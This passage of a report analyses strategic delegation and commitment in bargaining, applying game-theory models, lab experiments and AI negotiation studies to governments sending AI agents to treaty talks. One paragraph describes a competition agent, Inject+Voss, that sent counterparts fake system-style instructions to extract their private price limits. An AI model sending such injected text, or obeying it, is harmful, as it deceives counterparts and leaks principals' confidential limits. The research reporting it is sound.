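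A bargaining game in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) shows why it matters how likely the other side is to discover an agent's orders. B makes A a single offer of either 1 or 5 dollars out of 6, and both get nothing if A refuses. If A bargains in person, it will accept 1, so B offers 1. Suppose A instead sends an agent with orders either to accept any offer or to accept only 5. If B offers 1 whenever it can't see the orders, tough orders earn A 5 when B discovers them and nothing otherwise, while accommodating orders always earn 1. Tough orders are therefore better once the chance of discovery exceeds one in five. B can do this calculation too, so above that threshold it should assume the orders are tough and offer 5 even when it hasn't discovered them. A government that gives its agent tough orders might therefore want the other side to have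 a good chance of discovering them.

Koçkesen and Ok consider a harder case, in which B sees that A has sent an agent but never sees the contract. If B offers 5, it is sure to get 1. If it offers 1, it gets 5 from an accommodating agent and nothing from a tough one, so it offers 5 only if it thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to be tough. Two outcomes are possible. If B would assume any agent is accommodating, A saves the fee and bargains in person. If B would assume the agent is tough, A hires a tough one and gets 5.

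Koçkesen and Ok find only the second outcome reasonable. Nobody would pay an agent to accept 1 when they could accept 1 themselves for free, so if B sees an agent, B should conclude that the agent is tough. They prove a general version for games with a Nash equilibrium that the delegating side would prefer to the usual outcome. The proof assumes that the other side behaves rationally throughout, the agent is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates its contract. But people may not reason this way. Koçkesen and Ok mention that an experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the same kind of inference gave mixed results.

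The inference is weaker still for AI agents. In the model, an agent is useful only for its effect on the other side, but a real government may use an AI agent to save staff time or to keep talks going overnight, so B learns little from the fact that A has sent one. The theory also predicts less when both sides can hide their contracts. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, shows that any Nash equilibrium of the original game can then occur. If two sides simply name their demands at the same time, every division of the surplus is a Nash equilibrium.

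A could avoid all this by publishing the mandate, but a published limit also shows B how little it needs to offer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain over things like refunds and medical bills, models this effect with a simulated counterpart that changes its concessions by a fixed rule when an agent discloses a limit. A government therefore has reason to publish its agent's floor only when that floor is higher than the least it would accept itself, and if it publishes nothing, the other side can infer that the floor is low. Publication also helps only if B can check that the published mandate is the one in use.

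### How people respond to delegates

Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond to a delegate's presence for reasons that have little to do with commitment. Most use the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players act through delegates who had a financial incentive to get more for their principals. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether delegation was required or optional. When it was optional, 73% of proposers used one.

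Schelling's argument doesn't explain this gain, because a proposer's offer is final with or without a delegate. Responders may have blamed the proposer less for a low offer, or may not have wanted to punish the delegate by refusing it.

Responders who used a delegate under an arrangement the proposer couldn't observe got a smaller share. Fershtman and Gneezy think this happened because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Katz's reasoning predicts that such a delegate makes no difference, and Koçkesen and Ok's predicts that it helps, so the result counts against both as descriptions of how people behave. If the other side assumes that AI agents are accommodating, a government that sends one with secret instructions could likewise get worse offers than its minister would have. If those instructions set a high minimum, the agent would refuse the offers.

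Proposers do not always gain from using agents. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents who competed for the work, and found that proposals were significantly more generous when principals had to use agents than when they made the proposals themselves. They attributed the difference from earlier experiments to the responder's power to refuse and the form of the agents' contracts.

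*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) tests something closer to a mandate with a secret number. In some versions of this online experiment, the proposer set a maximum that the agent could offer. Responders knew which version they were in, but not what the proposer had chosen. The smallest offer they would accept did not differ significantly between versions where the agent had a maximum, a minimum, a fixed offer or only a suggestion. Each version had only about 40 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits Katz's argument and doesn't support the idea that B will concede more merely because A's agent has a limit.

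Since delegation can help proposers, they may be tempted to claim it falsely. Sutan and Vranceanu (2015), in *Lying about Delegation*, tested this with 255 participants at a French business school. Each proposer had 200 units to divide, and the responder's share could be either 80 or 30. The proposer could let a delegate decide or decide alone. Proposers who decided alone could admit it or claim that the delegate had decided. Those who admitted it had to offer 80, while those who lied offered 30 and paid the delegate 10 to act as a scapegoat. The responder couldn't check the claim.

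Of the proposers, 43% falsely claimed to have delegated the decision, 37% admitted making it themselves, and 20% delegated it. Responders accepted 72% of the low offers, compared with 66% in a version without lying, but this difference could be due to chance. In another version, delegates could refuse to be scapegoats, and 19% did. Lying still rose to 53%, and responders accepted 83% of the low offers from liars and 87% of those from real delegates. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders were more trusting because they expected someone in the chain to be honest.

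When delegates could not refuse, proposers who falsely claimed to have delegated earned barely more than those who admitted making the decision themselves, averaging 115 units against 114. When delegates could refuse, the averages were 130 and 120. Proposers who really delegated earned less than either group in both versions, partly because a delegate who made the low offer cost 30 units. The rules did not let proposers make a low offer and admit it was theirs, so the experiment can't show how responders would have treated such an offer. In a separate game without delegates and with slightly different payoffs, responders accepted 54% of low offers.

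A government could make the same false claim about an AI agent. A minister who personally approves every message could say that the system sets the terms, and the other side would see the same text either way. The experiment suggests that the claim might make a poor offer easier to accept, but not that it would make B offer more, which is the purpose of a tough mandate.

### Delegates who are hard to predict

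A state could also send a delegate whose preferences the other side can't predict. In *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020), a buyer and a seller know each other's valuations, but each can leave the decision to a delegate whose limit is randomly higher or lower than its principal's.

A variation on the treaty example shows how this can help. B makes a final offer on how to split the surplus of 10, and A would accept almost nothing if it negotiated in person. A instead sends an agent that is equally likely to be demanding or lenient. A demanding agent insists on at least 3.3 for A, while a lenient one will sign even a treaty that leaves A 3.3 worse off than no treaty. On average, the agent is no tougher than A. B can offer 3.3, which either kind of agent accepts, and keep 6.7. Or B can gamble that the agent is lenient and demand 13.3, which it gets half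 the time, for an average of 6.65. The safe offer is slightly better for B, so A gets 3.3 instead of almost nothing.

This fails if there is too much unpredictability. With limits of 4 in either direction, the gamble is worth 7 to B and the safe offer only 6, so B gambles. A then ends up either 4 worse off or without a treaty.

*Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) extends the idea to a shared project whose size is also negotiated. The delegate may gain or lose politically from each unit of the project, and the other side doesn't know which. The responder again benefits, and the parties always reach an agreement, even if both send unpredictable delegates, whereas Konrad and Thum found that talks over a fixed sum can fail. But the side making the offer may have to compensate the delegate for each unit, so it proposes a smaller project than the two countries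 would jointly prefer.

Lamprecht and Thum suggest choosing a delegate without a track record, because earlier negotiations reveal a politician's motives. A newly built AI agent would have none. But B must still know how unpredictable the agent is. If B takes it for an ordinary agent that shares A's preferences, B offers almost nothing, and the agent refuses half the time. In the model, A doesn't know the delegate's preferences either, so a ministry that followed this advice with an AI agent would have to let it sign treaties without knowing what it would accept.

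### Changing the mandate during the talks

Even if B can read A's mandate and sees a floor of 6, it may offer 5. A's agent would then refuse a deal that A prefers to no deal, but A can lower the floor first. If B expects A to lower it, the floor has no effect on B's offer.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) argue in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that a contract with an agent changes the other side's behaviour by committing the agent to a response the principal would regret if the agent had to carry it out. If that situation arises, the principal and agent can both gain from a new contract. If they can renegotiate easily, delegation has no strategic effect, whether the contract is public or secret.

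Some of the effect survives if renegotiation is difficult. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the principal can't see what the other side did. If an agent asks for looser terms, the principal can't tell whether the agent is facing a poor offer or just wants an easier job, and so has reason to refuse. This preserves the commitment in their example of an ultimatum game, but not in another example where the two sides want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They also discuss earlier models in which private information makes renegotiation difficult. In one by Mathias Dewatripont, a company signs a contract with a labour union to keep a rival out of its market, and later learns something that the union doesn't know. The contract can still deter the rival, even though the company and union are free to renegotiate it.

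Delay can also discourage renegotiation. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2000) model a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Because the interruption delays the talks, delegation keeps part of its commitment effect, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

An AI agent removes much of this difficulty. It can forward every message to the ministry, so the government knows what the other side has offered. The government doesn't have to pay it a new fee, and an official can rewrite its instructions in seconds. An ambassador who has spent months defending a position in public might object to abandoning it, or resign, but an AI agent ordinarily does neither. The remaining difficulty is the time ministers take to agree among themselves.

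A's government may not need to change its agent's mandate, because B's foreign minister can telephone A's and propose the deal the agent has just refused. A's government can also reject a draft its agent accepted, which gives B a reason to hold back its best offer until it is talking to someone whose agreement is final.

A government that wants its agent's limit to last can try publishing it, so that ministers would lose political support at home for abandoning it. Political scientists call this loss an *audience cost*. The commitment probably has to be precise. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for backing down from explicit nuclear threats, but not from ambiguous ones. By the same logic, ministers would lose more support for abandoning "we will not accept less than 6" than for abandoning "we will insist on a fair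 share".

A government can also have a machine carry out its threat automatically if negotiations fail. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the public to test whether automation makes a threat more credible. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO countries that might help Estonia. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. Threats that relied on an automated launch system had some advantage over explicit threats without one, but the evidence was somewhat inconsistent across the three studies. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending than ambiguous threats did.

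These answers concern an imagined nuclear crisis, and a dispute over who pays for power stations may be quite different. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that automation doesn't remove human choice, since people must design the system, switch it on and perhaps decide not to override it. In treaty talks, automatic retaliation would also carry the risks of strong delegation.

Software could hold an agent to its limit in less drastic ways. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on AI agents in supply-chain bargaining, suggests as a hypothesis for future research that a cap on the number of rounds, or a check that blocks unprofitable deals, could act as a commitment. Either would commit a government only to the extent that it was hard for the government to switch off.

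### The night before a deadline

Suppose the treaty talks end at noon tomorrow. A's agent has a floor of 6, B's last offer is an even split, and neither country has a fallback. At eleven tonight, A's minister considers lowering the floor to 5.

If the floor is secret, the minister should lower it. B doesn't know it exists and has learned little from the agent's refusals so far, since an agent without a floor might also have refused early offers, hoping for better ones. If A kept the floor, it would probably lose a treaty worth 5.

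If the floor is public and B can verify it, B has to guess whether the minister will lower it. Offering 6 before noon leaves B with 4 for certain, while holding at 5 leaves it with 5 if the minister gives way and nothing otherwise. Holding is better only if B thinks the minister is more than 80% likely to give way, so A only needs B to believe there is a one in five chance that the floor will still be in place in the morning. But the minister gains 5 by lowering the floor and nothing by keeping it, so unless the minister would also be penalized for lowering it, B can be almost certain that it will be gone by then.

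Now suppose the minister announced the floor on television, and backing down would do political damage that the government values at 2. The minister still gives way, because 5 minus 2 is better than nothing. B can work this out, so it waits. A ends up with 3, less than if it had never announced a floor. If the damage were 6, the minister would stand firm, and a B that knew this would offer 6. An audience cost helps A only if it is greater than what A would lose by having no treaty, or if B thinks there is at least a one in five chance that it is. If the cost is that high but B underestimates it, both countries lose the treaty.

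A legally required delay could take the decision away from the minister. If changes to an agent's mandate took effect only after 48 hours, A could not lower the floor before noon. But B's easiest reply would be to propose extending the talks by two days, and A's minister would want to agree. The delay commits A only if neither government can move the deadline or sign a treaty without the agent.

A delay that did hold would also stop A from correcting a mistake. If A learned at eleven that B had a fallback worth more than the 4 the floor leaves it, the minister could not lower the floor in time to save the treaty.

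## How often talks succeed when one or both agents are tough

In most of the models above, the agents always reach a deal. The Nash solution is a deal from the contract zone, and even Segendorff's tough agents agree on a treaty, though a poor one. Real talks can end without one, so a government choosing an agent has to weigh the better terms a tough agent might win against the deals it might lose.

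### A selection game in which talks can fail

Suppose A and B again have a surplus of 10 to divide and get nothing if the talks fail. Each government appoints either a moderate agent or a tough one. Two moderate agents split the surplus evenly. A tough agent facing a moderate one gets 7, and the moderate one accepts 3 because that is better than nothing. Two tough agents reach a deal only with probability *p* and split the surplus evenly if they do, so each government expects 5*p*.

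| | B's agent is moderate | B's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is moderate | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| A's agent is tough | A gets 7, B gets 3 | Each expects 5*p* |

If B's agent is moderate, A gets 7 with a tough agent and 5 with a moderate one. If B's agent is tough, A gets 3 with a moderate agent and expects 5*p* with a tough one, so the tough one is better when *p* is above 0.6. Above that threshold, both governments appoint tough agents whatever they expect of each other. At *p* = 0.7, three in ten talks fail and each government expects 3.5, although two moderate agents would get each of them 5.

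When *p* is below 0.6, a government that faces a tough agent does better by appointing a moderate one. If A appoints a tough agent first and B can see it, B appoints a moderate agent and settles for 3, and the talks always succeed. Each government therefore wants to appoint first, and if both hurry, both may appoint tough agents.

If neither government can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each appoints a tough agent with the same probability, *q*. A moderate agent gets its government 5 − 2*q* on average, and a tough one gets it 7(1 − *q*) + 5*pq*. Governments are willing to choose either kind only if these payoffs are equal, which happens when *q* = 0.4/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.2, half the agents are tough. Two tough agents meet in a quarter of the talks and fail in 80% of those, so 80% of all talks succeed and each government's expected payoff is 4.

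| *p* | Share of tough agents | Talks that succeed | Each government expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 84% | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 73% | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 70% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 4.5 |

Both governments do worst when *p* is 0.6. Up to that point, making it easier for two tough agents to reach a deal leads governments to choose tough agents more often, which causes more failed talks than the easier deals prevent. Both governments would do better if their tough agents could never agree than if they agreed half the time.

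In diplomacy, *p* is the chance that something rescues talks between two negotiators who are both holding out. One government may overrule its agent in time, the ministers may settle the matter by telephone, or the deadline may move. The surplus may also turn out to be larger than either side thought. If each side insists on at least 6, they cannot agree on how to split 10, but they can agree on how to split 12. An AI agent can raise *p* if an official can rewrite its mandate in seconds, or lower it if nobody can recall the agent before the deadline. The diplomatic record is a poor guide to *p* because failed talks often resume years later and governments rarely publish the limits they had set.

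The game also assumes that a tough agent never loses a deal with a moderate one. If such talks succeed with probability *r*, the tough agent gets 7*r* on average, which is more than the 5 a moderate agent would get only when *r* is above about 0.71. With these payoffs, a government could lose up to 28% of its deals with moderate counterparts and still do better against them with a tough agent.

### Why commitments collide

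Schelling's buyer and seller lost their sale because each made a binding offer before learning of the other's. Talks can also fail because each side hides what it could accept, but such commitments can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything about it.

Miettinen and Vanberg's *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023) describes Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which each side tries to commit to a demand without knowing whether the commitment will hold. If the chance of it holding is low enough, the only equilibrium is for both sides to make aggressive, incompatible demands.

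A simplified version shows why. A and B each commit publicly to a share of the surplus of 10, and each commitment has a 0.4 probability of holding, independently of the other. If only one commitment gives way, that government accepts whatever the other's demand leaves. If both give way, they split the surplus evenly. When both commit to 5, each is sure to get 5. But suppose A commits to almost 10 while B stays at 5. In 60% of cases A's commitment gives way and A still gets 5. In 24% A's holds while B's gives way, and A gets almost 10. In the other 16% both hold and A gets nothing. A now averages about 5.4 rather than 5, so it has a reason to raise its demand, and so does B. Once both demand almost everything, each averages 4.2 and 16% of talks fail. Neither will stop committing on its own, because it would then average only about 3.

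Unreliable commitments encourage large demands because each side can hope the other's commitment will fail. If commitments held more than half the time, demands of 5 and 5 could be an equilibrium, since a government that demanded more would too often get no deal when the other held to 5. But two demands for almost everything would also be an equilibrium, and if commitments held 90% of the time, 81% of those talks would fail. That would make *p* about 0.2 in the selection game.

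Later models add conditions that a government could check against its own case. Ellingsen and Miettinen found in 2008 that even a small cost of making a commitment can make an impasse much more likely. One possible reason follows from the numbers above. If B has committed to 5, A gets 5 whether or not it commits too, so it has no reason to bear the cost. But if A makes no commitment, B does better by demanding almost everything, and A's best reply to that is a large demand of its own. In Abhinay Muthoo's models, the parties reach a deal without waste, and commitments affect only its terms, because each side chooses whether to back down and both know how much each would lose by doing so. The minister who announced a floor on television was in that position as long as B knew how much political damage a retreat would do.

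Miettinen and Vanberg give an example of a commitment that fails by chance. Before a climate conference, a country insists that each country's cuts should be proportional to its net emissions per person. New research then shows that its own emissions per person are much higher than expected. Under its own principle, the country would now have to cut more than it had planned to offer, so its negotiators have an excuse to reconsider. A government could remove many such excuses by giving an AI agent a number with no argument attached. The commitment would then be more likely to hold. If the other government had done the same and the two demands were incompatible, the deadlock would also be more likely to last.

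### When people can bind themselves

Laboratory evidence favors commitment more than Crawford's model does. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over how to divide 12 euros. Each student played 16 rounds, always with a new partner. A proposer suggested a division, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so the surplus from agreeing was 10 euros.

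The experiment had three versions. In the first, an ordinary ultimatum game, the responder set a minimum that the proposer could not see. In the second, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the third, both players announced binding minimums at the same time and then saw each other's. No commitment could fail or be withdrawn.

Because the proposer would accept 2 of the 12 euros, a purely self-interested responder who can commit should demand the other 10, but nobody did. Responders who could commit demanded 6.4 euros on average, and most demanded an even split. When both players could commit, they risked making incompatible demands, but by the final rounds nearly everyone in both roles demanded 5 or 6 euros.

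By the end, pairs were 21 percentage points more likely to agree when only the responder could commit than in the ultimatum game, and 26 points more likely when both players could. Almost every pair reached a deal. Responders earned about 2.3 euros more a round than in the ultimatum game, while proposers earned about the same. Responders gained mostly because proposers who could see the responder's minimum stopped making offers that responders rejected, so deals that would otherwise have failed went through.

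Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the restraint to reciprocity and to a wish for both sides to have comparable opportunities. A general dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain it, because proposers in the ultimatum game had much the same advantage and used it far more aggressively.

The design made agreement easier in ways that treaty talks may not. Commitments always held, and both players saw them in time and knew how much there was to divide. An even split was easy to find. The only other obvious choice was a division of 7 and 5, which splits the surplus evenly and is only one euro away from an even split. Countries bargaining over emissions could think it fair to share the costs equally, to share the benefits equally, or to base shares on population or past emissions, and these rules may differ by billions. Two governments can therefore make incompatible commitments even if each asks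 only for what it considers a fair share.

People do not always moderate their demands when the other side has committed. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose the minimum they would accept and a penalty for abandoning it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the minimum credible. But responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, so the risk of an impasse did not restrain them.

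### When every country must agree

When more than two countries negotiate, the decision rule largely determines how much harm commitments do. Miettinen and Vanberg model several parties dividing a surplus over repeated rounds. At the start of each round, every party may commit to rejecting anything below a chosen share, and each commitment holds for that round with a fixed probability. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, without being bound by its own commitment, and the others vote on it.

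If the rule requires unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which delay wastes part of the surplus. Each party demands so much that a proposal can pass only if at most one of the commitments made by parties other than the proposer holds, and each hopes that the one that holds will be its own. Suppose each commitment independently has a 50% chance of holding. With three parties, a round ends in agreement 75% of the time. With ten, at least eight of the other nine parties' commitments must fail, which happens in only about 2% of rounds, so agreement would take about 50 rounds on average. If each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by a tenth, three parties would lose about 3% of the surplus on average and ten would lose 83%.

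Under unanimity, the parties may also avoid delay by making demands modest enough that all can be met. This is an equilibrium only if commitments are reliable enough and the parties few enough. With three parties, each commitment must hold at least half the time.

The model predicts immediate agreement under any rule weaker than unanimity, even one that requires all parties but one. The proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so each party has a reason to ask for slightly less than the others, and this competition continues until nobody gains by committing. Harstad's reluctant delegates face the same danger of exclusion. However, the model counts only the losses from delay, not the harm that a majority might do to the country it excludes, which is the usual argument for unanimity.

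Miettinen and Vanberg connect their result to organisations that need every member's consent for at least some decisions. The World Trade Organization missed a December 2002 deadline on access to medicines because one member withheld its consent. In 2022 Turkey's president publicly set terms for admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, which observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other allies. These cases fit the model but can't confirm it, since a country may also hold out because it objects to the proposal.

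Miettinen and Vanberg cite a 2005 model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which an alliance sends a more aggressive delegate to talks with an outsider if its members decide by unanimity rather than by majority. If two groups of countries that decide by unanimity bargained with each other, both might send tough agents.

A treaty between two countries needs both to agree, so no weaker voting rule is available. AI agents could at least shorten the time between rounds, and Miettinen and Vanberg find that delay does the most damage when sessions are far apart. As the gap shrinks towards zero, an equilibrium without delay always exists, but so do wasteful ones. Governments would also have to move faster, because agents that exchange offers every minute save little time if each new mandate needs a cabinet meeting.

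### What happens when AI agents bargain

Researchers have measured how often AI agents reach deals, mostly in simulated sales and contracts. The largest test is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran at MIT in February 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition had 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study that suggested round limits as a form of commitment.

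Agents with warm, empathetic instructions closed more deals. Dominant agents were good at claiming value when they reached a deal, but according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse. That wording follows the version published in 2026. The number of negotiations changed between versions, and an earlier version linked impasses to long conversations, which dominant agents tended to have, rather than to dominance itself.

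MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which one participant told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value overall. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

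Therapist 2.0 resembles the courteous agent with a firm floor in the treaty example. Its success suggests that a government's agent can be pleasant in manner and still pursue a demanding aim. But we can't tell from the competition what a higher floor does, because participants wrote tone, tactics and aims into the same instructions and nobody varied one alone. All the agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models may react differently to rudeness. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. A small country bargaining with its only gas supplier, for example, might put up with an unpleasant agent that someone buying a chair would walk away from.

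Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the talks. The agent asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. It claimed a great deal of value this way. An agent that knows the least its counterpart will accept can demand almost everything above that with little risk of losing the deal, which makes toughness much less dangerous than usual.

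*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. The Yale-led team gave five models the same instructions and had each one play both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The models held 15,000 negotiations over goods such as second-hand items, each lasting up to ten rounds. Every agent had a private price limit, and in two thirds of the negotiations some price was acceptable to both sides.

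In those cases, the seller that opened most aggressively also closed deals most often. OpenAI's o3 began at about three times its limit, while the other models began at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any other seller. It reached a deal in 95.6% of its negotiations as a seller and took 77% of the surplus in those deals. In delegation theory, an agent that opens high but concedes quickly is not hawkish, because it ends up willing to accept ordinary terms.

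Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to a hawkish seller. It gave up less of its remaining margin in each round than any other model. It closed only 91.7% of its sales, the lowest rate among sellers, but captured 72.6% of the surplus in those it closed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 closed 95.2% and captured 57.7%. By holding out, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between three and four more sales in every hundred than GPT-4.1, but its better terms more than made up for them. With failed sales counted as zero, it captured 67% of the available surplus, against 55% for GPT-4.1.

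Buyers that conceded quickly could still fail to reach a deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, closed 86.4% of its purchases and got 24% of the surplus, the worst result on both measures. Its talks were the shortest, and Bergemann and colleagues link its low deal rate to a tendency to walk away. A real agent can therefore concede readily on price and still be quick to quit, a combination that the selection game leaves out.

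The averages also give a minimum for the chance that two such agents agree. As a buyer, o3 closed 98% of its deals across five opponents, including another o3. It must therefore have closed at least about 90% with itself, even if it closed every deal with the other four. The same calculation gives at least 83% for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these models are a fair stand-in for tough agents, *p* is well above 0.6, so every government would want a tough agent and relatively few talks would fail. But both models could concede all the way to their principals' true limits. If two agents each insist on a fixed minimum, and those minimums add up to more than the surplus, they cannot agree and *p* is zero unless somebody intervenes.

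Comparisons between models don't isolate toughness, because o3 may be a more able negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen3 models, so each model can be compared before and after training. Training them first to imitate negotiations conducted by a stronger system roughly doubled the share of the surplus they captured, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the deal rate but reversed part of the improvement in terms. These results show the trade-off between better terms and more deals that delegation theory assumes. A developer could make the same model tougher or softer, perhaps unintentionally, through the choice of what to reward.

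A high deal rate can also be a bad sign. In a third of the Yale cases, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, sellers accepted a price below their own limit 5% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its talks with o3, while o3 never did so against itself. A tough agent can therefore raise the number of agreements by getting a weaker one to accept terms outside its mandate. If the weaker side's parliament then had to ratify the treaty, it might refuse.

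In the supply-chain study, hard bargaining reduced the surplus by delaying agreement. The study's nine models negotiated contracts over quantities and payments and agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, whereas fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. At the study's discount rates, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The agreement rate doesn't reflect this kind of loss, but it has the same effect in the selection game as failed talks. If two tough agents always agreed but used up 30% of the surplus first, each government would get 3.5, the same as at *p* = 0.7.

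The most capable models took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, but some of the extra rounds were useful. The contracts they found were worth more in total, before counting the delay. They also never accepted a contract that lost their own side money, whereas the weakest models did so 19.2% of the time. As agents become more capable, talks may therefore take longer but produce fewer deals that a government would regret.

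The supply-chain study also comes close to testing strategic delegation. A firm's real cost of waiting is fixed, but its agent acts on the level of patience set in its instructions, so the firm can make the agent more patient than the firm is. That setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. However, each agent knew the other's patience setting, which a government could not assume.

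In other settings, the choice of model may matter more than the mandate. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees had agents trade books for them. Researchers reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The two findings are compatible, because book traders' instructions are very different from a number for patience that both sides can see. But even if an official writes a mandate carefully, two models may not be equally tough with it.

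*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games with more than two players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they still earned the most. In a game with many chances to trade, a player whose proposal is rejected loses only one of them, whereas a state negotiating a treaty may have no other partner and no later round.

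### What commercial games leave out

A buyer who can't agree on a price for a chair simply goes without it, but a failed negotiation between governments may lead to a tariff or a war. Suppose that failure in the selection game leaves each government with −5 instead of 0. If *p* is 0.2, this deters enough tough appointments to leave both governments better off. The share of tough agents falls from a half to a quarter, 95% of talks succeed, and each government expects 4.5 instead of 4. If *p* is 0.85, both still appoint tough agents, and each expects 3.5 instead of 4.25. The worse breakdown outcome helps both governments when *p* is below about 0.72 and hurts them above that. The benefit also depends on their judging *p* correctly, since governments that overestimate it will appoint too many tough agents and lose more from each failure.

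Most of the experiments end after a single negotiation, but states negotiate with each other repeatedly. A government that holds out over emissions this year may find its neighbour less helpful over fishing rights next year. It may also accept a failed negotiation now to be more credible later. The deal rate in one negotiation is therefore weak evidence of whether the tough agent was a good choice.

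These tests also don't let principals intervene during the talks, as a minister could. The person who writes the instructions then waits for the result. Intervening may save talks that two AI agents would have let fail. But it also makes it safer to appoint a tough agent, which in the selection game can increase the number of tough agents faster than the interventions save deals.

Finally, most of these results average over a varied field of opponents, as if an agent met its counterparts at random. But a government usually knows which country it will face, and that country may choose its agent in response. A tough seller's good results against five commercial models show only that toughness works against those models. If every opponent switched to an equally tough agent, the relevant figure would be how often two tough agents agree when neither can relax its mandate, and none of these tests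 measures that.

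## Which agents principals choose when they have a choice

In the selection game, each government works out whether a tough or moderate agent would earn more and appoints that one. Economists have studied a similar choice in laboratory experiments, with firms in place of governments, and most participants did not choose the aggressive agent.

### Aggressive managers who did not pay

In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000), 72 students in Berlin played the owners and managers of firms. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each owner picks one of two contracts for its manager. Everyone sees both owners' choices, and the managers then decide how much to produce. One contract rewards profit alone. The other adds a bonus for sales, so the manager has a reason to produce more than would be best for profit. A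 rival who has seen that contract should then produce less to stop the price from collapsing.

In theory, two managers without a bonus produce 20 units each. If only one has the bonus, that manager produces 28 and the rival cuts output to 16. If both have it, they produce 24 each, and both owners earn less than they would without bonuses. The experiment ran for 15 simulated years in three versions. The table shows an owner's earnings per output decision, in points.

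| Who has the sales bonus | Theory | Same rival throughout | New rival each year, four decisions a year | New rival each year, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither manager | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Only the owner's own manager | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Only the rival's manager | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Both managers | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, an owner earns more by offering the bonus whichever contract the rival chooses (450 rather than 400 in one case, and 290 rather than 260 in the other). Yet owners offered it in only 18%, 16% and 27% of cases in the three versions. They were right not to offer it more often, because in every version owners actually earned less with the bonus, whichever contract the rival had chosen.

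The bonus cost money because the other manager didn't cut production. Managers without a bonus who faced a rival with one produced between 21 and 23 units on average, rather than cutting back to 16. Huck and colleagues interpret this as punishment, and suggest that people dislike ending up behind someone else enough to give up some of their own pay. The bonus did the least damage in the version with one decision a year, and owners chose it most often there, though that difference could be chance. In the other two versions, they chose it less and less over the years.

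A government would have the same problem if B's minister turned down 4 out of 10 because A's agent had demanded 6. But the two firms in the experiment were identical, so each manager could see that equal profits were possible. Huck and colleagues report a suggestion by Chaim Fershtman, an economist who helped develop the theory, that it might predict behavior better when firms have different costs and some inequality is unavoidable. Few pairs of states are equal, and B may also be bargaining through an AI agent with orders to sign anything better than no treaty. That agent would take the 4 unless it had learned in training to refuse unfair offers.

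### Hawks, doves and elections

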